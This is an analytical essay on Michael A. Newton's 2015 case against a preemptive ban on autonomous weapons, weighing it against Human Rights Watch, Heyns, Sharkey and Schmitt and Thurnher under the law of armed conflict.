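# Michael A. Newton's case against a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons

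## The rules of war and the call for a ban

Michael A. Newton is a law professor at Vanderbilt University who writes on the law of armed conflict. In *Back to the Future*, Newton (2015) argued against a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty that would forbid them before any army had fielded one. He held that the law has always adjusted to new weapons as they appeared. He expected some states and armed groups to ignore a ban, and he thought a well-designed machine might obey the law better than soldiers do. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a treaty that lets them act only by consensus, and the question was still on their agenda in 2026.

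### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African jurist, was the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killing. Heyns (2013) adopted this definition in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* and noted that the US Department of Defense and the campaigning group Human Rights Watch both endorsed it. "Autonomous" here means only that a program, rather than a person, picks the target, and doesn't imply anything like free will.

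A remotely piloted drone therefore falls outside the definition, because its pilot decides whether to fire. Software that only recommends a target or a response also falls outside it, at least formally. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes how Israel's Iron Dome worked at the time. Radar detected an incoming rocket, the computer sent an operator a recommended response, and the operator had to decide almost at once for the interceptor to arrive in time. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, said of a comparable American system that the operator has half a second to overrule the machine, and that few people will challenge what they take to be its better judgment. For this reason Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person supervising it, if the supervision was too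 limited to matter, and Heyns took the same view.

The Israeli Harpy also blurs the line. It loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, and dives on the source if it finds no match, without anyone approving the particular attack. Heyns listed the Harpy among weapons already in use but wrote that no one had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, even though the Harpy seems to fit his own definition of one. In March 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, held a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons and recorded that no internationally agreed definition existed (ICRC, 2014). "Preemptive" was therefore a slightly inaccurate word for the ban, though it fitted the machines that campaigners mostly had in mind, which would hunt people in crowded places.

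### The rules a weapon has to meet

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire on an enemy rifleman but not on a civilian farmer in the next field, unless the farmer has joined the fighting.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Shelling a large ammunition dump can be lawful even if a passing driver will probably die, but flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry is unlawful. An attack is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

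Attackers must take precautions before and during an attack, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. For example, if an aircrew has the fuel and time to circle again and find out whether a truck carries soldiers or schoolchildren, it must do so.

A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires every party to conduct one. The United States never joined the protocol but, as Heyns noted, set up a review procedure as early as 1947. States conduct these reviews themselves, in good faith, and need not publish the results. As an example of how a state can avoid a review, Human Rights Watch cited the Predator drone. American military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review the drone once it carried Hellfire missiles, because drone and missile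 had each passed a review separately.

The Martens Clause, first adopted in 1899, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies, so a new weapon is not permitted merely because no treaty mentions it. Human Rights Watch thought that autonomous weapons might breach the clause, and cited a survey in which more than half of the respondents found killing by an autonomous robot unacceptable. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who favours developing such weapons, helped run the survey and cautioned that its sample was too small for the results to be more than descriptive.

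### Telling a fighter from a civilian

The case for a ban starts from distinction, the rule that attackers must tell fighters from civilians. In recent wars many fighters have worn no uniform, and soldiers have had to recognise them by what they do. Human Rights Watch asked readers to imagine a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, and hold fire, whereas a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. Human Rights Watch did not think better equipment would solve this, because it held that people read one another's intentions partly by sharing emotions, and that machines have no emotions.

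Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, made the engineering argument. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) objected that robots could neither tell combatants from non-combatants nor ensure a proportionate response. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) explained in more detail why robots can't tell the two apart. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers may establish that something is a human being, but not much more. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but this is of little use with moving people in smoke, and British teenagers were evading surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

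Sharkey next argued that even with perfect sensors, a computer would need a procedure for identifying civilians, and nobody can define "civilian" in a programming language. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense, while the 1977 protocol defines a civilian negatively, as a person who is not a combatant. The machine would also need common-sense reasoning about what is happening around it. The Harpy can distinguish hostile radars from friendly ones, but it cannot tell whether a radar stands on an anti-aircraft post or on the roof of a school.

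These points have not aged equally well. Sharkey's point about sensors described the equipment of 2012. His point about definitions applies mainly to hand-written rules. A program trained on labelled examples needs no written definition of a civilian, although people still have to label the examples, and they disagree about the difficult ones. His case therefore rests mostly on the point about common sense. Here Sharkey was more careful than those who turned his views into slogans. He expected some limited visual discrimination, in narrow conditions, within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, and conceded in a footnote that some unforeseen development could change his mind. This is a good argument for not relying on such machines in 2012, but it does not show that they are impossible.

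### Weighing lives against advantage

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the munition and delivery method that will do the least incidental damage once someone has decided to strike. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, a target lies near a school with 200 children in it, and good software may mean that 50 die instead of all 200. The hard problem is whether to strike at all, which requires someone to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, though the two have no common unit.

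Human Rights Watch illustrated the difficulty with an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus may turn into the street. The leader's military value depends on who the leader is and how the war is going. International courts judge such attacks by what a reasonable commander could have expected, and according to the standard commentary on the protocol, the decision depends on commanders' common sense and good faith. Human Rights Watch concluded that no one could program a machine to reproduce that judgment.

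Arkin had proposed a way to do it, which he called an "ethical governor". In its first stage, the software runs yes-or-no checks on whether the attack breaks any legal prohibition and whether the machine's orders require it. If the attack passes, the software estimates the likely military effect and civilian damage numerically, and releases the weapon only if the result satisfies its constraints. Arkin himself thought it too early to know whether this would work. Sharkey replied that the governor has no contact with the world and would depend entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built, to tell a granny in a wheelchair from a tank.

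Sharkey also objected to the vocabulary. Arkin's design includes a variable named "guilt" that rises with each recorded violation until, past a threshold, the machine stops firing. Sharkey compared it to a thermostat. The comparison undercuts much of the loose talk about humane robots, but it is a weaker objection to the weapons themselves, because a thermostat can keep the residents of a care home safe without being ethical. Sharkey agreed that the law does not require a machine to be ethical or humane, only that people use it with restraint.

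### Restraint and blame

Human Rights Watch accepted that a machine would not shoot out of fear or rage, but objected that it would also lack the pity that can make a soldier hold back. A soldier who faces a child pointing a gun may be legally entitled to fire but still look for another way. Troops sometimes refuse when their ruler orders them to shoot their own people, and a ruler with autonomous weapons would no longer have to worry about refusal. Leaders might also go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers could die in it, leaving civilians in the war zone to suffer more of the harm.

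This last worry also applies to drones and high-altitude bombing, and Heyns considered the objection that it would condemn every technology that protects one's own side. He answered that reducing the risk to soldiers differs in kind from eliminating it, because a conflict in which one side risks only money is closer to one-sided killing than to war. Whether the difference is one of kind seems debatable.

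Human Rights Watch also found no satisfactory person to punish if an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. This rule would cover a reckless deployment, but not an attack that no one foresaw. A programmer would be liable only if he or she had intended the crime. Victims, who are often poor and displaced, would have to sue the manufacturer themselves in a foreign court. Punishing the robot would not deter crimes or satisfy anyone. Campaigners call this problem an accountability gap, meaning that no person could be held responsible for some unlawful harm by an autonomous weapon.

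Some opponents of autonomous weapons thought this case relied too heavily on claims about what machines could not do. When the political scientist Charli Carpenter welcomed the report on the blog Duck of Minerva, a reader who shared its aim complained that it was "filled with unsupported assertions about what machines can't do" and questioned how well soldiers understand intentions. The reader predicted that a campaign built on civilian casualties would get stuck in arguments about the limits of AI and end in codes of conduct and a cautious rollout instead of a treaty. The reader thought a human right not to be killed on the decision of a machine would be a better basis for the campaign.

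### Power over life

Heyns's report rests much more on that ground, so he could concede several advantages to the machines. He accepted that they would not act from revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they "do not rape". They might disarm or immobilise a person whom a soldier would have killed, and leave a digital record for investigators. A soldier unsure whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to stay alive, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if fired upon. Heyns also reported the argument that, if machines came to follow the law better than people, armies might have an obligation to use them. He thought a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might pass the legal tests, but one might not pass if it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes.

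He then asked whether it might still be wrong to let the machines decide whom to kill, even if they could comply with the law and would save lives on average. If so, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify their use. He argued that a human being must make the decision to kill and take personal responsibility for each life lost. Because machines "lack morality and mortality", he held, they should not have power over life and death. This objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as much as to killing civilians, unlike the arguments from distinction and proportionality.

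No advance in engineering can refute this objection. But if the machines saved lives, as Heyns himself supposed, anyone who holds to the objection must accept additional deaths to keep the decision in human hands. The objection also assumes that human killing in war normally includes a moment of deliberation worth preserving. Heyns claimed only that delegating the decision would remove deliberation where it was feasible, and in a firefight it often is not.

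### A ban or a pause

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a treaty and national laws prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They wanted the treaty to also cover weapons under only nominal human supervision, but left the exact limit of acceptable autonomy for further study.

Heyns asked for less than a ban. He called on every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. The list omits development, and the eventual framework might permit some uses. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year. A pause looks too weak if his objection of principle is right, but he did not ask states to settle the principle first. He and the campaigners agreed that the matter was urgent. A weapon's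 risks are hard to know before it exists, and governments and companies are hard to persuade to give it up once they have invested in it.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded the ban. Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the campaign in New York in October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity* came out, and it launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on development, production and use. Several member groups had worked for the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and for the 1995 protocol that preemptively banned blinding lasers. Newton tends to conflate the ban with the moratorium Heyns proposed, writing of a campaign for a moratorium while arguing against a ban. The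 difference matters to his case because Heyns's moratorium would have allowed research, though not the field testing that Newton also wanted.

States first discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council. He asked for a "collective pause", according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 states agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty through which governments restrict particular weapons by consensus.

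The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* counted 87 participating countries, compared with the "some twenty-seven" in Newton's essay. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, described the main common ground as "meaningful human control", the demand that a person, and not only a program, control each use of force. The participants did not settle how much control would be enough or agree on whether the law needed changing. Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who spoke at the meeting, told the Arms Control Association that many states considered existing law a robust framework for new weapons, while Heyns argued that new legal concepts would be necessary.

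## Newton's argument

Newton served in the US Army for more than 21 years, first as a tank officer and later as a lawyer for special forces units, according to *Michael A. Newton, JD*, the U.S. Arctic Research Commission's biography of its former commissioner. From 1999 to 2002 he was senior adviser to the State Department's ambassador for war crimes issues. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Michael Newton nominated by the United States* (2018), he also helped negotiate the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, which set out what prosecutors must prove for each offence.

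Newton's 2015 essay opens with the fear that autonomous weapons might become so common and so hard to control that good-faith human judgment no longer limits war. Campaigners for a ban could have raised the same fear, but Newton complained of "pre-demonization", meaning that people were condemning the weapons before anyone knew what they could do. He also suspected that some supporters of a ban wanted to punish the United States for its drone strikes abroad. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether a ban is a good idea.

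### Law follows technology

Newton first argued from history that states have usually changed the law of armed conflict after seeing what a new weapon or tactic did, and have seldom banned whole classes of weapon based on a forecast. He likewise expected legal debate about autonomous weapons to follow new capabilities "as night follows day".

One of his examples is the crossbow, which the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, tried to ban in 1139 as "hateful to God" because it let men of low birth kill knights. The ban fell out of use when firearms arrived. His other main example is the bombing of entire cities in the Second World War. In response, states adopted Additional Protocol I in 1977, which forbids attackers to treat a whole town as a single target. They must now identify each military objective in the town and judge distinction and proportionality separately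 for each.

The crossbow ban is a poor precedent for a preemptive ban because armies already used the weapon. By Newton's own account, it also protected the standing of knights, not the lives of civilians. City bombing is a much better example of the law adapting, but the protocol came thirty-two years after the war ended, and the bombing had already killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Campaigners want a preemptive ban so that states do not have to learn from mass civilian deaths again.

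Newton also cited a 1963 judgment of the Tokyo District Court, which held the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki disproportionate although no treaty mentioned atomic bombs. The court reasoned that a prohibition on a new weapon can follow by analogy from existing rules or from their underlying principles. This supports Newton's case because it shows that general rules can apply to a weapon their drafters never imagined. But the judgment came eighteen years after the bombings, and its appeal to underlying principles resembles campaigners' use of the Martens Clause, which Newton rejected as a basis for a ban a few pages later.

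### Whether the Martens Clause can support a ban

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. He wanted to end a dispute between great and small powers over how much authority an occupying army should have. Newton called the clause "something of a diplomatic grab-bag". He quoted Theodor Meron, then president of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who doubted that it had ever had any influence on the battlefield, and the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who counted it among the "legal myths of the international community". Newton found no diplomatic history or state practice since 1899 that could support a broad ban on autonomous weapons. He therefore considered it "unprecedented and unwarranted" to base a ban on so brief a text.

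Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), a rebuttal of sixteen objections to a ban, answers a similar argument from two other lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. They held that the Martens Clause matters only where the law has a gap, and that such gaps are rare. Human Rights Watch replied that there is a gap, because general rules such as distinction apply to autonomous weapons but no rule deals with them specifically. It cited an American tribunal at Nuremberg, which had treated the clause as a legal yardstick for cases that specific provisions do not cover, and the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. On this basis, Human Rights Watch argued that a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is arguably already unlawful, and that the clause should at least guide the reading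 of doubtful rules. It added that the clause had influenced the protocol banning blinding lasers.

In 2018, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that experts read the clause in three ways. Some think it only reminds states that customary law still applies when treaties are silent. Others think it is an independent source of law, under which a weapon could be illegal simply because it is inhumane. Cassese took a middle position, using humanity and public conscience to interpret rules that are in doubt, so Newton and Human Rights Watch both drew on the same article by him. The United States told other governments that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted that the clause's principles were relevant to the moral questions.

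Newton is probably right that the Martens Clause cannot outlaw these weapons by itself. The clause gave states a reason to adopt the laser protocol, but they still had to negotiate it as a treaty. But his argument does little to weaken the campaign's actual proposal for a new treaty, because states can agree to ban any weapon without a precedent under the clause.

### The evidence about public conscience

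Human Rights Watch used opinion surveys as evidence of the public conscience. In May 2013 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. Carpenter (2013) reported in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* that 55 per cent opposed it, 26 per cent favoured it and 18 per cent were not sure. Human Rights Watch's 2016 figure of 68 per cent opposed leaves out those who were not sure. Human Rights Watch also reported that 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel were opposed, but a sample of 1,000 probably included few of them.

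The second survey that Human Rights Watch cited in 2016 was weaker. Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) describes an online questionnaire in fourteen languages, open to anyone. Nearly half of the 1,002 respondents lived in the United States, Canada or South Korea, and Open Roboethics initiative's *2015 Report* (2015) acknowledges that it lacked representative numbers from all 54 countries. Fifty-six per cent of those who answered the question said that nobody should develop or use the weapons.

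Human Rights Watch overstated two other results from this survey. Respondents were asked to suppose that states were going to ban certain types of autonomous weapons, and to choose the type they most wanted banned. Sixty-seven per cent chose all of them and 14 per cent chose none. Human Rights Watch reported that 67 per cent wanted an international ban. Everyone, including people who favoured the weapons, was also asked what they thought was the main reason for rejecting them. Thirty-four per cent answered that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, and Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that 34 per cent rejected the weapons for that reason.

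However, later polls with larger samples support the same conclusion. In December 2020, Ipsos polled nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, and 62 per cent opposed using autonomous weapons while 21 per cent supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) notes that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll and that the samples in ten of the countries were richer and better connected than the general population. In February 2026, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans wanted a human always to make the final decision on lethal force.

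In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country found the latter least acceptable. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less favourable to that use, but their objection was only weakly related to their views on military AI in general.

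Whether this dislike amounts to a dictate of conscience is less clear. Gallup found in 2025 that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but that 53 per cent would support it if other countries developed them first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had similarly found in 2016 that opposition weakened when people read scenarios in which the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Carpenter disputed his approach in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). What people accept under the pressure of a scenario may differ from what their conscience tells them, but so may a quick answer to an online poll. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2018 that polls are not a sufficient measure, because the wording of a question affects the answers and respondents may not have thought about the morality. It gave more weight to experts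 and governments, and counted 26 states in favour of a ban that April. The polls are therefore fairly good evidence that most people dislike these weapons, but much weaker evidence that the law already forbids them.

### Judging what is feasible

Newton gave more weight to an objection based on the wording of the law. Many of its rules require soldiers to do what is possible in the circumstances. They must take feasible precautions, warn civilians before an attack unless circumstances do not permit it, and give people in their custody medical care "to the fullest extent practicable". What is feasible depends on how things looked at the time to a reasonable soldier, who often had poor information.

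Newton valued this latitude. During the work on the Elements of Crimes, some civilian delegates wanted to make the seizure of civilian property lawful only in cases of "imperative military necessity". He thought this double threshold would have paralysed commanders and exposed them to prosecution for honest judgments. He understood how much the law leaves to the judgment of the person at the scene. He admitted that such reasoning "seems almost unimaginable" in a computer-programmed weapon, and wrote that in our hearts "we simply trust humans more".

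He nonetheless thought technology might supply the missing judgment. He pointed out that nobody who negotiated the 1977 protocols could have anticipated the internet or smartphones. A future machine might weigh a situation without passion or prejudice, change tactics as the facts changed, and immediately share what it learned with other machines, without the language barriers that divide allied troops. Such machines could follow the law more often than soldiers do, even if they sometimes failed, and a ban would prevent later policymakers from choosing them.

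The history of surprising inventions is a fair reply to anyone who calls such a machine impossible, but it doesn't make this particular invention likely. It also gives reason to doubt Newton's confidence that the law will keep up. Much of what he describes is faster communication, which would also help a human commander. Human Rights Watch argued that a machine without passion would also lack pity, and cited a retired US Army Ranger's research on killing in war. He had found a resistance to killing so strong that many soldiers die before they can overcome it. The research is mostly about reluctance to kill enemy fighters, and Human Rights Watch reasonably assumed that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians.

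### Three possible benefits

Newton ended with three ways in which autonomous weapons might serve the purposes of the law. He offered these as research goals, which could be met only if engineers first overcame the barriers that keep machines from making the complex decisions the law requires. Sharkey and Human Rights Watch thought these barriers might be insurmountable. Someone who agrees with them has no reason to expect the benefits, and Newton gave no technical evidence that they are wrong.

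The first benefit is better distinction. Newton imagined a weapon that could strike a terrorist hiding among human shields and spare the shields, or recognise the signature of a weapon that had just fired and hit only the people responsible. Both examples conflate accuracy in hitting a target with skill in choosing one. Tracing a shot to a particular window does not reveal who else is in the room. Human Rights Watch also observed that weapons can be just as precise when a person decides whether to fire, so precision alone is not a reason to remove the person.

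Newton's case is stronger if the law is less demanding than critics suppose. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction, which forbids targeting civilians and attacking indiscriminately. If so, an autonomous weapon would not be unlawful merely because it sometimes made mistakes, as soldiers do. It would still have to be accurate enough, and better identification may not reduce civilian deaths if an army uses it to attack more targets. Jungherr and colleagues note that AI-enabled target selection reportedly let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in 2026, and that reports of civilian casualties followed. This is only indirect evidence, since it concerns software that supports human decisions.

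The second benefit is deterrence. Militias often commit atrocities where they feel beyond the reach of any law, and Newton called getting armed groups to comply one of the most insoluble problems in the field. He suggested weapons that recognise a particular person by face, eye scan or DNA, and call off the attack if they have the wrong person. His example was Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, whom the International Criminal Court has sought since 2005. Ugandan authorities might send a machine into the jungle that would pursue him until it had "either immobilized or killed" him.

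This example mixes lawful targeting with punishment. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack an enemy commander for his part in the fighting, whether or not he has committed a crime. They may not kill him for past crimes, which are for a court to judge, and they must stop if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. If the conflict is over, stricter policing rules allow killing only as a last resort to protect life. Newton calls the target a "perpetrator" and wants the machine to deter others, which is the language of criminal justice, but he describes no trial. To pursue Kony lawfully, a machine would have to determine whether the conflict was still going on and whether he was surrendering, and his fingerprints or DNA would not help with either.

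The example also does little to show that the machine must be autonomous. A drone could search for Kony's face and attack only after a person approved. Any government could also use the same machine against a dissident by entering the dissident's face instead of a warlord's.

The third benefit Newton saw is less destructive fighting in cities. More and more people live in cities, where armed groups also take shelter. Bombs and missiles cannot root out fighters who live among civilians, and fighting from street to street endangers still more people. Newton hoped for "tailored" autonomous weapons that commanders could switch on at chosen times and places to strike only insurgents. He admitted that this "seems fanciful at present".

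Fighters are also hardest to tell from civilians in crowded cities, so this benefit depends more than the others on solving the problem of distinction. Armies also might not limit the weapons to the uses they were designed for. Human Rights Watch recalled that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a lawful strike on a lone military target in an empty desert. Armies then used the munitions widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

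### What the argument supports

Newton's three benefits make a reasonable case for research but a much weaker one for allowing the weapons into use, because he described what a good machine might do rather than what armies were likely to build. He also wanted field testing, which goes beyond laboratory research, but did not say how anyone could test a machine's judgment of civilians in a real war without putting civilians at risk.

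Newton's advice on timing is in tension with his historical argument that law follows technology. He urged people to say what they want from autonomous weapons early enough to shape them, so that society does not have to adjust its norms to weapons already in the field. An early treaty could do that. For example, it could forbid machines to attack people without human approval while permitting research on recognising civilians, and engineers would then know what to build. Newton answered that slow diplomacy would produce a poor text and that determined states and armed groups would ignore it. This objection concerns how treaties work in practice and does not refute the case for early rules.

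Unlike many opponents of a ban, Newton did not claim that existing law is enough. He came close when he wrote that its standards "automatically expand to suit any new form of warfare", but elsewhere he said that new technology has made legal reforms necessary and that the law "will adapt as needed". He also endorsed the view of the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman that autonomous weapons could fit within "a modified understanding of legal and ethical norms". He did not say who would modify these norms or what should happen in the meantime.

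Newton repeatedly assumes that the machines are "fully vetted", but his essay never explains how the vetting would work. Weapons reviews would have been the obvious place to start, yet he never mentions Article 36. Buchan (2026) lists the questions a proper account has to settle, including who must conduct a review, what it must cover, when it must happen and which legal standards apply. These questions matter more for a weapon whose behaviour depends on software and surroundings than for a rifle.

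Newton seems not to have published on autonomous weapons since 2015. The selected works in ICC Forum's *Profile of Invited Expert "Newton"* include none on the subject, although a book he edited in 2019 on the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual may touch on it. In *Reframing the Proportionality Principle* (2018), he described proportionality as the outer boundary of a commander's discretion, again assuming that a human commander decides.

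## Can existing law govern a machine's decision to attack?

Newton trusted the law of armed conflict to govern autonomous weapons but hardly explained how its rules would apply to them. Two years earlier, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, had tried to explain this in *Out of the Loop*. They concluded that existing law would permit some uses of these weapons and forbid others, and that there was no legal case for banning them all.

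### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

The argument separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A rifle is lawful, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. Unless a specific treaty forbids it, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it cannot be aimed at a military target, its effects cannot be limited, or it causes needless suffering. For example, nobody can limit the effects of a contagious disease, and shells filled with glass that X-rays cannot detect in a wound cause needless suffering.

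None of these tests depends on whether a person or a program chose the target. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) agreed in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They also addressed the objection that some of these weapons would be uncontrollable because nobody could fully predict their software's choices. They answered that the rule against uncontrollable weapons concerns harmful effects that escape control, not a weapon's choice of target. This seems a fair reading, though the rule's drafters were hardly thinking of weapons that choose targets.

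Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91 show how the two kinds of illegality differ. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt and Thurnher argued similarly that an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians could lawfully attack tanks in remote desert, or operate from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes, as long as its range or programming kept it there. A weapon intended for cities would have to distinguish civilians from fighters, or it would be unlawful in itself.

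The two sides are therefore closer on distinction than they sound. Both would forbid sending a weapon into a town if it cannot recognise civilians. They disagree mainly about who must judge an attack, and when.

### Moving the judgment forward

Schmitt and Thurnher had no doubt that a machine could estimate civilian harm, which armies already calculate by a standard method. But the estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack. That officer still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage, which varies with the state of the war. An attack that destroys a headquarters and kills five civilians gains more early in a war than when the enemy is nearly beaten.

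They did not expect machines to make that judgment soon. Instead, a person would make it in advance and program the result into the weapon as a limit. For example, a commander might decide that destroying a tank could justify at most one civilian death. They thought this limit generally reasonable in intense fighting. Software might later raise the limit if the weapon met a group of tanks, or a tank heading for the front. If even one death would be too many and nobody could adjust the limit, the commander could not use the weapon.

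They proposed to handle doubt about a person's status in a similar way. The law presumes a person is a civilian if there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A program might lower its estimate of the probability that someone is a combatant if the person is the size of a child, and raise it if the person has just launched a missile. The weapon would hold fire if the estimate was below a set level.

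On this account, the numbers only determine when the weapon must stop, much as orders restrict soldiers. The commander makes the legal decision and must know which limits the weapon contains and judge whether they suit the place. Schmitt and Thurnher conceded that the longer a weapon runs without new human input, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the decision to launch it generally becomes.

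### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches an autonomous weapon at 06:00 to search a marked area for enemy tanks for 40 minutes. The weapon recognises tanks well but civilians less well, and its program forbids any attack that it calculates would kill more than one civilian. Enemy jamming will probably cut the radio link.

Suppose the area is empty desert. Schmitt and Thurnher would require the commander, before launch, to do everything feasible to check that no civilians are there, perhaps by sending a surveillance drone ahead, and to ensure that the weapon cannot stray. If it destroys a tank at 06:30, the attack is lawful although nobody approved that particular strike. Human Rights Watch accepts that such a strike could arguably comply with the general rules, but objects that armies would not limit the weapon to the desert. That objection is a reason for a new treaty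 but does not make the strike unlawful.

Now suppose the area lies beside a town. The drone shows an empty road before launch, but at 06:25 a bus with 20 passengers breaks down next to a tank. The weapon finds the tank at 06:30.

For Schmitt and Thurnher, the commander's main duties fall at 06:00, when he or she must consider what traffic to expect, whether the weapon would notice a bus, and whether a limit of one death suits the place. The commander must use a weapon under human control instead if it would endanger civilians less, with no lower chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. If buses pass every morning and the weapon cannot recognise them, the launch is unlawful. At 06:25 the commander must call off the attack if he or she learns of the bus and can still reach the weapon. If the weapon fails to detect the bus at 06:30 and kills the passengers, the attack's legality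 depends on whether the launch was reasonable given what the commander could have known.

Human Rights Watch holds that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack, and that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. When the weapon is deployed at 06:00, nobody knows which tank it will find or who will be next to it. Someone has to weigh 20 lives against a tank at 06:30, but no person does, and the weapon only compares two numbers, even if it then holds fire.

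Ordinary missiles are a good precedent for judging an attack by the circumstances at launch. If a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot and dozens of civilians arrive while it is in the air, the soldier has not committed a war crime. But that soldier chose the depot and knew roughly what stood around it, whereas in the invented case the weapon selects the target itself, five minutes after the bus has stopped there.

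The duty to cancel also poses a problem for Schmitt and Thurnher. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, but no person can notice this if nobody is watching. They answer that a commander who expects to lose contact should treat the launch as the last chance to judge. This is persuasive for a five-minute search over a closed road, but much less so for a 40-minute search beside an open one, where their own point about stale judgments counts against the launch. Existing law can therefore restrict how long and where such a weapon searches, but it sets no numerical limit, and commanders will draw the line differently.

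### Whether a person must decide each attack

Human Rights Watch concluded that human control is meaningful only if it covers each attack. Control at the design and launch stages would not be enough, because parts of a large program can interact in untested ways, and a system that learns may change in the field. A person who decides on each attack can respond to unforeseen events, answer for the result in court and refuse on moral grounds.

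The better reason for this demand is that the facts can change after launch, as when the bus breaks down, even if the weapon works exactly as its designers intended. Unpredictability is a weaker reason because a landmine is very predictable, yet nobody controls whom it kills.

It is disputed whether the law already contains such a requirement. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argued that it does not. He reads the rules on precautions as requiring an analysis without requiring that a person do it, and he thinks a machine may one day do it as well as a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the same rules as addressed to the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. It holds that any AI used in an attack, including software that only advises, must leave those people able to make the judgments the rules require.

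Jensen goes further than Schmitt and Thurnher, who reassured readers that people would keep making the judgments the law requires. If Jensen is right, their reassurance is only a prediction about the technology, and armies could lawfully stop using human judgment once the machines were good enough. He also points out that states disagree widely on the matter, which is good evidence that they have not agreed on a prohibition but does not show that they would accept a machine's judgment.

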